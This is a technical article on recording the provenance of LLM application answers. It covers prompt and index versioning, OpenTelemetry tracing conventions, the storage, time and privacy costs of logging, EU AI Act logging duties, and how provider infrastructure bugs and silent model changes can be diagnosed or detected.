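In MLflow's *Prompt Registry*, the text of each saved prompt version is immutable. A team can move an alias, such as "production", from version 8 to version 9 without changing its application. The registry can also store model settings with a prompt, and engineers can edit those settings without creating a new version. If an engineer raised the temperature stored with version 9 from 0.2 to 0.8, the assistant's answers would become much more variable, but answers from before and after the edit would all be labeled "version 9". A manifest that contains the temperature itself would show the difference.

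In *Use prompts in deployed applications*, Databricks advises developers to load prompts by an alias, such as "production", so that they can change a prompt or undo a bad edit without redeploying the product. But if the log contains only the alias, nobody can tell from it which version of the prompt an old answer used. The software should look up the version behind the alias and save it with each answer. The time of the switch doesn't reliably identify the version, because an application keeps a prompt that it loaded by alias in memory for 60 seconds by default, so two servers may be using different versions for up to a minute after a switch.

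An experimental MLflow feature links each trace to a Git branch and commit, and saves any uncommitted edits. If someone tries a quick fix on a test server and forgets to commit it, the record still includes the fix. MLflow's documentation claims that this ensures "complete reproducibility", which is too strong because Git contains only the code and whatever other files the team puts there. The article index, the order database and a provider's model are usually stored elsewhere.

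MLflow's LoggedModel comes closest to a ready-made manifest. Despite its name, it represents a version of a whole application. According to Databricks, it holds the application's configuration and parameters and usually links to the code through a Git commit, and MLflow can link traces to it. MLflow also automatically links the LoggedModel to the prompt versions that the application loads from the registry, according to Databricks' *Track prompt versions alongside application versions*. The refund team could add the index snapshot and embedding model as parameters, but would have to write the code that looks them up.

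### Tracing with OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives programs a common format for logging their operations. A span is the record of one operation, such as a model call, and a trace is all the spans with the same trace ID. The project's conventions for generative AI specify a name for each piece of information, so that one company's software can read another's logs.

These conventions are still unfinished. Boyu Wang (2026) of the software company TrueFoundry reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and that the repository had no official release as of August 21. Holloran (2026) reports in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that everything in the repository still had the status "Development" in early December, so field names can change.

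Such changes complicate comparisons over time. The database company Greptime (2026) lists them by release. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider from gen_ai.system to gen_ai.provider.name, and version 1.40 added a span for retrieval. OpenTelemetry tells developers whose tracing software used version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old names by default. If the shop updates its tracing software and switches to the new names in the same week that the assistant gets worse, a search for one name will miss the traces recorded under the other.

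OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* provides separate fields for the model that the application requested and the one that responded, such as "gpt-4" and the more precise "gpt-4-0613". It also recommends recording the sampling settings. The messages, system prompt, tool descriptions, search query and retrieved documents are optional, and OpenTelemetry leaves them out by default because they may contain personal information. A team that keeps the default settings can see which model answered a call and how long it took, but can't read the prompt.

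The fields also don't record the whole configuration. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list from before the move, includes a prompt's name and a data source's ID, but not the version of the prompt or of the data source's contents. A team could use the field for an agent's version to store the hash of its manifest. Developers can also add their own fields, though other companies' software won't be able to interpret them.

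When the prompt's text is missing, the input token count is one of the few remaining clues that the prompt changed. But as Holloran points out, providers count tokens differently when they reuse part of an earlier prompt from a cache. OpenAI's count includes the cached tokens, while Anthropic's leaves them out. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, 9,000 of them cached, OpenAI would report 10,000 and Anthropic 1,000. A team that records these figures unchanged and switches from OpenAI to Anthropic might conclude that its prompt had shrunk by 90%. OpenTelemetry's conventions require the total, so tracing software has to add the cached tokens to Anthropic's figure.

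Several open-source tracers build on OpenTelemetry. Traceloop's *GenAI Semantic Conventions* describes additional fields that the company's tracer, OpenLLMetry, uses to log prompts, responses and token counts. Langfuse records traces and stores prompts, and can link a model call to the prompt version it used. Tracing tools can still use different names for the same field. In a forum post, *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, a user of the web company Vercel's AI toolkit complained that the toolkit used its own field names. Langfuse and another tracer, Phoenix, therefore could not read the toolkit's prompts and responses without an adapter.

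Engineers must write the code that connects each framework to the tracer. They have to find suitable places to record data, match the framework's operations to the standard fields, test the result, and repeat the work when the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an attempt to give much of this work to AI agents, with engineers reviewing the agents' plans and code.

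### What each tool covers

In the table below, "as a file" means the tool can save the item if the team gives it the file, and "by hand" means the team has to add its own field or note.

| Tool | Dataset version | Prompt version | Retrieved passages with index version | Model version | Serving build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVC | yes | as a file | index as a file, no passages | as a file | by hand |
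| lakeFS | yes | as a file | index as a file, no passages | as a file | by hand |
| MLflow | fingerprint and source | yes | passages in traces, index version by hand | yes | by hand |
| Weights & Biases | yes | yes | passages in traces, index version by hand | yes | by hand |
| ML Metadata | yes | by hand | by hand | yes | by hand |
| OpenLineage | optional field | by hand | by hand | by hand | by hand |
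| yProv4ML | as a file | as a file | no | as a file | by hand |
| MLflow2PROV | if MLflow has it | if it is in Git | no | if MLflow has it | no |
| OpenTelemetry | by hand | name, with optional text | optional passage IDs, index version by hand | name | a code from OpenAI only |
| Langfuse | by hand | yes | passages in traces, index version by hand | name | by hand |

The team could cover most of the refund assistant's manifest by using, for example, DVC for the articles, MLflow for prompts and code, and OpenTelemetry for individual runs. It would still need its own way to record the index version, and it could learn about the serving build only from whoever runs the model.

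Teams may not record everything their tools can. Padovani and colleagues describe provenance as underused in machine learning for three reasons: there is so much data that collecting it slows programs down and visualizing it is hard, adding the tracking code takes work, and the benefits come late. They offer no figures for how many teams record each item. These three reasons suggest that teams will mostly have what their tools save automatically, which for OpenTelemetry doesn't include prompts or retrieved documents.

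### Why retrieval is hard to pin

The refund assistant's search relies on embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar vectors. The index stores a vector for every passage. When a customer asks a question, the software turns it into a vector and looks for the passages with the closest vectors.

Many indexes change in place. If the shop corrects an article at 10:05, the software may replace the old vectors within seconds. Searches at 10:00 and 10:10 then use different content under the same index name. To restore the earlier state, the team needs either a snapshot of it or an older snapshot and a complete log of the additions and deletions since then. If the index changes only once a day, it is simpler to save a numbered snapshot for every rebuild.

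The embedding model can change too. Search systems often measure the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose an old model gives a text the vector (1, 0), and a new model rotates every vector by 90 degrees, so the text's vector becomes (0, 1). Similarities among the new model's vectors are the same as before, because rotating two vectors together doesn't change the angle between them. But the similarity between the text's old and new vectors is 0. If the team upgrades the embedding model for questions and forgets to recompute the vectors for stored passages, the search may return nearly arbitrary results even though no article has changed.

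Large indexes add another source of variation. Comparing a question with hundreds of millions of stored vectors takes too long, so many products use approximate search, which checks only some of them. One common method, HNSW, links each vector to several nearby ones and follows these links toward the question. The links depend on the order in which the software adds the vectors and on random numbers it draws while building the index. Two indexes built from the same articles can therefore return different passages. Their files can also have different hashes, which is why the manifest contains the hash of the article list.

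Suppose an approximate search finds each of the ten closest passages with a probability of 95%. If the misses were independent, two separately built indexes would both return all ten for only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of questions. In practice, misses tend to cluster on particular questions, so the true figure would differ. The shop can avoid this problem by using exact search, because its index is small. If its articles yield 10,000 passages, each represented by 1,000 numbers, an exact search takes about 10 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second.

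Live web search is even harder to pin to a version. A website's owner can edit or delete a page, and a search engine can change its ranking or show different results in different countries. If a log contains only a page's address and the time of the visit, that address may lead to different text a week later, or to nothing. Unless an archive copied the page, the only dependable record is the text the product saved when it made the request.

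### What to store for each retrieval

How much the refund team needs to save depends on what it wants to find out later:

- To see what the model received, it needs the exact text of the passages in their original order, after any shortening. The trace can contain hashes that point to a separate store, which keeps each passage only once.
- To repeat the search, it needs the final query, because many products rewrite the customer's question before searching. It also needs the query's vector or the version of the embedding model, the index snapshot, the number of results, any filters, and the version of the ranking program.
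- To find out why an article was missing, it needs the list of articles in the snapshot and the rules for cutting them into passages. It helps to save the IDs and scores of the next 40 passages as well, since they show whether the right article narrowly missed the top ten or wasn't close.

Document IDs alone can mislead an investigator. OpenTelemetry's optional field for retrieved documents should contain at least an ID and a relevance score for each one. Suppose the trace for the customer with the shoes lists "returns-guide, 0.87". The shop has since corrected the guide, so an engineer who looks up that ID finds the correct limit of 14 days. She might conclude that the new model misread the guide, when the assistant actually received the old version, which said 30 days. Adding the hash of the passage to the trace would prevent this mistake.

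Saving the retrieved passages lets engineers rerun a model on the same input without repeating the search. They don't need to restore the index unless they suspect that the search caused the change.

### Records that share no identifier

Even complete records are hard to use if nothing connects them. A database join matches rows from two tables by a shared identifier. To follow a wrong answer back to training data, an investigator needs a chain of joins, from the answer to its trace, then to the model version, the training run and the dataset.

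Suppose the shop had trained its own refund model. DVC would identify the dataset by its hash, MLflow would identify the training run by a run ID and the resulting model as "refund-model, version 4", and the production trace might record only "refund-model". Each record could be correct, but nobody could tell from the trace which run produced the model. The trace needs an identifier that also appears in the registry, ideally the hash of the weights. Converting everything to one format would not supply that identifier, although Padovani and colleagues rightly point out that proprietary formats make it harder to combine records.

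Similar gaps occur elsewhere. The program that builds the index may log a build number that the search software never receives. A tool's log may contain a different request ID from the one in the assistant's trace, for instance because a server between them did not pass the trace ID along. A spreadsheet of test scores may include the date of each test but not the manifest. A customer's complaint may include a screenshot of an answer but no response ID.

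Without a shared identifier, engineers often match records by time. This works if the whole product switches versions at once, but companies often introduce a new version gradually. Suppose half of the shop's requests go to the new configuration for a week. The old one answers 92% of its requests correctly and the new one 85%, so the team sees an average of 88.5%. If each trace included the manifest's hash, the team could separate the two groups and see the seven-point difference. It can't separate them by time alone, because both versions ran all week.

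When another company runs the model, the customer can rarely establish a response's full provenance. A trace contains the model name the provider returned and perhaps a response ID. For OpenAI's models, OpenTelemetry also has a field for the system fingerprint, a short code that represents the setup behind a response. If the code changes, the customer knows that something in the setup has changed, but only OpenAI can connect the code to a particular build or training run.

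## What recording costs in time, storage and privacy

Adding a manifest's hash to every answer takes the refund team a few dozen bytes per answer. Recording everything that went into the answer adds more overhead, and recording how each training example shaped a model adds still more. In published measurements, the slowdown ranges from under 1% to a factor of five, mainly because the recorded units differ so much in size.

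### Time

If a program pauses to write each record, recording lengthens the run by a fraction r/w, where r is the time spent writing a record and w is the time spent on other work per record. When a record takes a millisecond to write, recording each five-second model call adds 0.02% to the running time. Recording every matrix operation, if each takes a tenth of a millisecond, makes the run eleven times as long.

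Researchers have measured the overhead of recording at several levels of detail. Rosendo, Souza and colleagues (2026) used Flowcept, the Oak Ridge system described earlier, to record AI agents that analyze plant images for biologists (*Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL*). Bountris, Thamsen and Leser (2025) tracked the tasks of scientific workflows on a computer cluster (*HyProv*). At a finer level, TensProv links each row of a prepared dataset to the input rows it came from (Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao, 2025, *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines*). Akinwale and Lee (2026) recorded how much each training example contributed to every update of a model's weights (*ProvQML*).

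| System | Recorded unit | Workload | Baseline | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowcept on the Genesis platform | agent decision, model exchange, code execution or supercomputer job | 40-day plant experiment | same system without recording, run times not given | under 1% more run time |
| HyProv | change in a task's state | synthetic workflow with 1,000 tasks, run five times | none | 0.06 processor cores on average, 0.23 at most, and 1.46 GiB of memory |
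| TensProv | row | three data-preparation pipelines with 1,000 to 32,561 input rows | a method that records every cell | under two seconds, and 10 MB instead of 4,012 MB for the largest dataset |
| ProvQML | one value of one training example, in every iteration | logistic regression on a spam dataset, 100 iterations | Radlog, which fits the same model without provenance | 273 seconds instead of 54 |

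These figures measure different things, so they can't be ranked on a single scale. The Genesis figure is plausible because the recorded steps are slow. The agents take three to ten seconds to answer a typical question about published data, and analyzing an image takes about ten seconds. One percent of ten seconds is 100 milliseconds, enough time to write many small records. HyProv's figure covers only its own components, not the databases from which it fetches logs and measurements. Bountris and colleagues did not test whether the workflow itself ran more slowly.

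ProvQML's records are far more detailed. The spam dataset describes about 4,600 emails with 57 numbers each, or about 262,000 values. ProvQML saves an entry for every value in each of the 100 iterations, so it saves about 26 million entries for a model with 57 weights. The fivefold slowdown was the largest in the comparison, and part of it may come from other differences between ProvQML and Radlog, which are separate programs. Akinwale and Lee tested only simple models and left neural networks to future work.

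TensProv keeps a coarser record than the cell-level method but can still trace individual cells. On the largest dataset, the cell-level method needed 384 times as much memory as TensProv. For steps that add, drop or combine columns, TensProv saves a short string of bits that shows which columns the step used or kept. One string is enough for the whole table because such a step treats the columns the same way in every row.

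The clearest evidence that the slowdown from recording depends on granularity comes from *LIMA* (Phani, Rath and Boehm, 2021), an older system whose developers varied the amount of work per record within one program. LIMA traced every matrix operation while the program processed two million rows in batches. Tracing slowed the program substantially with batches of two or eight rows, but moderately with batches of 32 or more, because each record covered more arithmetic.

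LIMA also saves space by storing a loop's repeated pattern only once. In a smaller test with 10,000 iterations, this reduced 400,000 lineage items (24 MB) to 10,000 (630 KB).

LIMA can even make a program faster overall, because before running an operation it checks whether the cache already holds a result with the same lineage. When a program fitted a linear regression many times with different settings, much of the matrix arithmetic was the same each time, and reusing it made the search up to 12.4 times as fast. With parallel processing, reuse made it 2.6 times as fast. Nikolic reran the experiments for *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2021 Paper* and got similar performance in all but one. The gain depends on how much work is repeated. A neural network trained once became only 15% faster, through reused data preparation, and an assistant that answers a new question each time has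 even less to reuse.

### Storage

An agent's records grow quickly because the model receives the whole conversation again at every call. Suppose an agent makes 50 calls and its context grows by 1,200 tokens each time. If the software saves the full context of every call, it stores

1,200 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,200 × 1,275 = 1,530,000 tokens,

or about 6 MB at 4 bytes per token. If it saves only what is new in each call, it stores 1,200 × 50 = 60,000 tokens, or 0.24 MB. For n calls, the full contexts take (n + 1)/2 times as much space, which is 25.5 times here. Doubling the number of calls to 100 raises the full version to about 24 MB and the short one to only 0.48 MB.

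*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a real session in which AI agents ran laboratory experiments for two hours and 38 minutes. They made 148 model calls, which used 7.75 million input tokens and 97,000 output tokens. At 4 bytes per token, the inputs would take up 31 MB and the outputs 0.4 MB. The session cost $15.45, while storing every input in full would cost about a third of a cent a month, even at 10 cents per gigabyte per month.

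Disk space is therefore rarely a reason to throw away the text of an important run. It matters more for products with many long runs, and the amount used depends heavily on the software. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) gave eight agent frameworks the same model and the same questions about 600 KB of documents. Six kept enough to reconstruct the conversation, but their records averaged from 0.33 MB per task for OpenAI's Agents SDK to 5.10 MB for LangGraph. In another test, where agents read a 2 KB status file 200 times, LangGraph left 323 MB on disk because it saved the full history at every step.

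Yu and colleagues then stored each large block of text only once, under its content hash, and replaced the copies with references. The records of the seven frameworks that had saved anything shrank by factors of 4.8 to 32.7, and all the restored files passed the checks.

These complete conversation histories did not always include the system prompt, which the refund team would need. Only two of the six frameworks saved it with the run. Three others kept it in the program's code, and LangGraph had none in this test. Yu and colleagues also took the boundaries between calls from a separate log when they checked that they could rebuild the model's inputs.

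### What each saving loses

Many projects record least during deployment, the stage where the refund team's problem arose. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) reports a finding by Foalem and colleagues that machine-learning code contains the most logging statements for training and the fewest for deployment. A team that does record its deployed product can save time and storage and protect privacy in several ways, but most of them make some later question harder to answer.

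In **asynchronous capture**, the program puts records in a buffer and keeps running while another process stores them. In HyProv's largest test, half of the events reached the provenance graph within 23 milliseconds and 95% within 131. If the program crashes, it may lose the records still in the buffer, including those from just before the crash. If the buffer fills up, the software has to slow the program or drop records. Numbering the records lets an investigator see that some are missing.

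Some capture software requires no changes to the program's code. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) describes adapters that monitor databases, message queues and file systems from outside the program. These adapters can't record anything that stays in the program's memory, such as a prompt that the program assembles and sends directly to a model.

Deduplication by hash loses no content if the software also saves an ordered list of the blocks in each call. A log of new content alone is riskier because it assumes that the model always receives everything that came before. The bug that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning would be hard to see in such a log, which would contain the reasoning but not show that later calls lacked it. In the 50-call example, the lists of blocks would contain 1,275 references of 32 bytes each, adding only 0.04 MB to the 0.24 MB of text.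 With deduplication, however, one damaged block can still affect thousands of traces.

**Sampling** keeps a random share of runs. If the refund assistant gives 10,000 answers a day and the team keeps 5% of the traces, it has 500 a day, enough to estimate the overall success rate. But when a particular customer complains, there is only a 5% chance that the team kept her trace. If a fault affected 20 customers, there is about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that the team kept none of their traces. The software should keep or discard each run as a whole. If it decided separately for each of a run's five steps, all five would survive in only about one run in three million.

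**Keeping full detail only for failures** is difficult because software can't always recognize a failure. The answer "30 days", for example, causes no error message. Investigators also need details of correct answers for comparison. Suppose 1,500 of the 10,000 answers are wrong, and the outdated gift guide was in the model's input for 90% of them. There would be strong reason to suspect the guide if it was in the input for 10% of the correct answers, but not if it was there for 90% of those too.

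A team can avoid this problem by keeping all known failures and a random 5% of the other runs. In the example, the team would store 1,500 wrong answers and about 425 correct ones. It also has to record the sampling rate, or someone may later conclude from these traces that 78% of the answers were wrong. The team has to keep every trace for a while before deleting any, because complaints often arrive days later.

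**Recomputing intermediate data instead of storing it** works well for ordinary data processing. TensProv keeps a pipeline's original data and final output, but recreates most intermediate rows when someone asks for them. If a step drops a column, TensProv can repeat that step for just the requested rows. If a step fills in missing ages with the average age, the result depends on the whole column, so TensProv saves that step's complete input. In tests on census data, most queries that required recomputation took milliseconds.

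This method needs the old code as well as the old data. If a programmer has since fixed a mistake in the averaging step, the new code will produce the correct age, but the model was trained on the wrong one. The method suits model calls even less, because a repeated call can give a different answer and the provider may have withdrawn the model. Yu and colleagues say that model outputs generally can't be regenerated. The refund team should therefore save the model's answers and the results of its searches and order lookups, but it can recompute token counts or the differences between two prompts. Re-runs also cost money.

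### Privacy

The refund assistant's traces contain names, addresses, purchases and whatever else customers type. Each saved copy adds to the risk of a leak, so a team has reasons to limit its records even when storage is nearly free. Restricting who can read the traces instead preserves the evidence but slows down the people who need it, as Anthropic's engineers found during an investigation in 2025.

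Redaction, which removes sensitive details before the software saves a trace, can also remove the evidence needed to explain a failure. Suppose a new version of the order lookup fails whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe. If the software replaces every name with "NAME", the team can see that some lookups failed, but not that the affected customers were called O'Neil and D'Angelo. The team could still find the pattern by testing the lookup with invented names, but only if someone thinks to include apostrophes.

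A trace should at least show where data is missing. The coding agent in *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems* (Aryan and Ekaputra, 2026) saves a marker for each redacted field and the name of the redaction profile, but not the removed value. An investigator can then tell a redacted field from an empty one. The structure of a run also takes little space. The agent's session history took up 18.5 KB.

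If records always use the same pseudonym for a person, such as "customer 5127", an engineer can follow her through several conversations without learning her name. However, re-running the trace with the altered text no longer repeats the original request exactly, and the model may answer differently.

Replacing short or predictable data with an ordinary content hash does little to hide it. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that hashes a billion of them per second can try them all in ten seconds. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this. Yu and colleagues point out a similar risk in deduplicated storage, where equal hashes reveal that two organizations have saved the same text. They recommend a separate store for each organization.

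Deduplication also complicates deletion. If several traces share a block of text, deleting one trace removes only its reference to the block. The software has to count the references and erase the block when none are left. If a customer asks the shop to erase her messages, the shop has to find every block that contains them.

After such a deletion, nobody can repeat the customer's request. Routine deletion can also erase whole periods. If the shop deletes traces after 30 days and notices a slow decline 45 days after it began, it no longer has any answers from before the decline. It can reduce this loss by keeping some records longer than others. Manifests and overall test scores normally contain no personal data, so the shop can keep them for years. It can also keep a permanent set of invented customer questions and use them to compare an old configuration with a new one, as long as it can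 still run the old one. These records would help find a general regression, but wouldn't explain why a particular customer received a particular answer.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will make logging compulsory for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants or banks use to assess creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system operates.

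Articles 19 and 26 require providers (who develop the systems or sell them under their own name) and deployers (who use them) to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. This period must be at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026. The trade association Leaseurope says the duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 for those built into products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, which include the three articles on logs.

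The refund assistant would not normally count as high-risk, so these articles would not require the shop to keep its traces. A company they cover could comply and still lack the evidence to explain a change in behavior. For most high-risk systems, Article 12 gives the purposes of the logs but doesn't list what they must contain, and it doesn't expressly require full prompts, retrieved passages or the version of the serving software. The six-month minimum can also be too short. If a company replaced the model in its hiring software eight months ago and keeps logs for only six months, it can no longer compare current decisions with the previous model's.

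## Changes that leave the model's name the same

Even a team that keeps every log may not find the cause of a regression, because its logs don't record some changes. The refund assistant's manifest records the name of the model that answered, but not the serving build. The name identifies the weights that the provider intends to run. The hardware and software that turn those weights into text can change while the name stays the same, and some requests may not reach those weights at all.

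### What happens below the name

A provider can change any step in how it handles a request without renaming the model. When a request arrives at the provider's API (the interface through which customers' programs use the model), a router sends it to one of many servers. Software there converts the request into tokens. The server's chips then run the model's calculations in a particular number format, using instructions that a compiler has prepared for that type of chip, and sampling code picks each token of the answer.

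Some rerouting is deliberate. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that look for suspicious activity in requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and send high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. Harmless requests are occasionally rerouted too. OpenAI started with checks on whole accounts, so one customer could lose access to the newer model while another kept it. In this case, the API's request logs show which model responded, so a team that saves the model's name can separate the responses by model.

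Other changes don't affect either name. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's investigation of complaints that Codex, its programming assistant, had gotten worse. The engineers tested each type of hardware, found slightly worse results on some older machines, and stopped using those machines. They also compared the tokens that reached the model across several months of API versions and found two extra newlines around the tool descriptions, which they concluded did not affect the model's performance. But a customer who hashed her own prompts could not have detected the newlines, because the API software added them after she sent the request.

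### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all three. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains the bugs in more technical detail than the company usually publishes.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
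|---|---|
| August 5 | About 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 start going to the wrong servers |
| August 25 | A faulty setting on TPU servers starts to corrupt some answers |
| August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both dates) | New sampling code exposes an old compiler bug |
| August 29 | A routine change in load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, increases the misrouting |
| August 31 | Misrouting peaks at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour |
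| September 2 | Anthropic reverses the faulty setting |
| September 4 | Anthropic deploys a routing fix and reverses the new sampling code for the model Haiku 3.5 |
| September 12 | Anthropic reverses the sampling code for Opus 3 |
| September 16 | The routing fix has reached Anthropic's own platforms and Google's, but not yet all of Amazon's |

The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming feature that would allow inputs of up to a million tokens. Routing was "sticky", meaning that once a server had handled a request, it was likely to get the follow-up requests too. Some users therefore received repeated bad answers, while others saw nothing wrong.

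About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even a low error rate can affect that many people if they send enough requests. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 44 requests has a 30% chance of at least one error. Sticky routing would concentrate the same number of errors on fewer people.

The risk also depended on where a customer bought access. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service, while on Google's Vertex AI it affected less than 0.0004%. So two companies could record the same model and have quite different chances of getting a bad answer.

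The faulty TPU setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The problem affected only Anthropic's own API, where it lasted about three days on two larger models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and about eight days on Sonnet 4.

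The compiler bug had a longer history. To avoid nonsense, Claude's sampling code chooses only from the most likely tokens, typically those whose probabilities add up to 99% or 99.9%. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers discovered that on TPUs the code sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround.

That earlier problem came from rounding. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. In the 16-bit format, the probabilities 0.400 and 0.401 both become about 0.4004. In a simplified version of the fault, one step calculates the highest probability in 32 bits and gets 0.401. The next step works in 16 bits and keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.401. The most likely token's probability is now rounded to about 0.4004, so the code throws that token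 out.

In August 2025 the engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch. They believed this solved the root cause, so they also removed the workaround, which had been hiding a separate compiler bug. The software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens quickly. This method should make mistakes only among tokens so unlikely that they hardly matter, but the compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results. This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it also depended on which operations ran just before or after and whether debugging tools were turned on.

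A comparison of old and new configurations would have correctly identified the new sampling code as the trigger. It would not have shown that the faulty part was older, or that the workaround mattered. Anthropic could not determine exactly which models the bug had affected. It confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and received complaints about Opus 3 consistent with it. Its engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution. Anthropic then switched to an exact method, which had become fast enough to use.

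### Why the diagnosis took weeks

Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic began investigating only late in the month, after the complaints had become more frequent. Its evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a programming assistant makes a syntax error and then corrects it, a test that grades only the finished program records a success.

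The engineers also could not freely read the bad conversations, because Anthropic's privacy controls limit when its staff can see users' exchanges, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protected users but kept the engineers from seeing the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs.

The reports Anthropic did have seemed to contradict each other because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine. Anthropic says it lacked a clear way to link the reports to its recent changes. It would have had one if each answer had carried an ID that could be traced to the server pool, chip type and sampling code version used.

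Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process and developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions of its software from broken ones. It also planned to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, where a routing error would show up.

### What one more recorded field is worth

Anthropic didn't publish how often the misrouted requests failed, so suppose that 0.8% of the refund assistant's requests go to a faulty pool of servers where its success rate halves, from 92% to 46%. The overall rate then falls by only 0.008 × 46 = 0.368 percentage points, to 91.632%. By the formula for comparing two proportions, a team that looks only at the overall rate needs

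n = 7.84 × (0.0736 + 0.0767) / 0.00368² ≈ 87,000

graded answers from before the fault and as many from after it. If each trace includes the server pool, the team can compare the faulty pool with the others directly:

n = 7.84 × (0.0736 + 0.2484) / 0.46² ≈ 12.

On average, 1,500 requests yield twelve answers from the faulty pool. At 10,000 requests a day, 1,500 requests take under four hours, while 87,000 take almost nine days. The team also has to grade only 24 answers in total, instead of 174,000.

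The figure of 12 answers per group is rough. Because of sticky routing, several answers may come from one conversation, so the team should take each from a different customer. The team also doesn't know in advance that the pool is the field that matters. If it tests 20 fields and tightens the significance level for each from 5% to 0.25%, it needs about 23 answers per group instead of 12.

The overall rate is useful for detecting the fault only when the fault spreads. When 16% of requests go to the faulty pool, the rate falls by 7.4 points, and about 295 answers per period are enough to detect the drop. Anthropic's misrouting reached that level in its worst hour, more than three weeks after the bug appeared.

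OpenAI's engineers added this kind of field during the Codex investigation, changing the feedback command so that they could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had run the model. They were soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. They also trained statistical models to predict whether users kept using Codex, based on details such as the program's version, the time of day, the server cluster and the hardware. The predictions gave some support to the finding about older machines. Another bug, in code that restricts which tokens the model may choose, made some answers switch languages mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

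The engineers also reduced what they had to record by removing more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of code on or off, often for only some users. Sixty independent switches allow 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, configurations.

Tibo reports that the team found no large issue that explained a consistent decline, and attributes the complaints to a combination of smaller faults and changes in behavior over time. For example, a growing share of sessions became so long that Codex had to summarize the conversation and start again from the summary. The team's tests confirmed that performance got worse as the number of summaries in a session grew.

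### Detecting a change from outside

Customers can't add fields to a provider's logs, but they can send the same request repeatedly and check whether the responses change. Doing this with a benchmark is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method that works when the provider returns log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model computes for possible next tokens. If a token's probability falls from 70% to 65%, the model will usually still pick that token, but its reported log probability changes at once.

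The method sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output, and saves the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. The numbers vary a little even when nothing has changed, so it repeats the request and averages the results for each token. If aᵢ is the average for token i in the earlier period, bᵢ the average in the later one, and m the number of tokens, the test statistic is

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₘ − bₘ|) / m.

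For instance, if the averages for three tokens move from −0.3, −1.6 and −3.0 to −0.4, −1.4 and −3.0, S is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0) / 3 = 0.1. To check whether chance could produce such a value, the software repeatedly shuffles all the responses into two random groups and counts how often S is at least as large.

Chauvin and colleagues tested log probability tracking on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They made these versions by training the models further, deleting weights or adding random noise. They measured accuracy as the probability that a method gives a higher score when comparing the original with an altered model than when comparing the original with itself, so guessing would get 0.5. Log probability tracking reached 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeating 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for a method that compares longer pieces of text. Checking once an hour for a year at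 GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents with log probability tracking, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer texts.

The method could often detect a single training step on one example. All the methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of training that takes less compute and changes the weights much less.

The researchers then monitored 189 live endpoints every hour, some of them for months. An endpoint is one model as one provider offers it. Using a strict threshold, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 involved open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation from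 the providers, outsiders can't tell how many of the 37 were false alarms.

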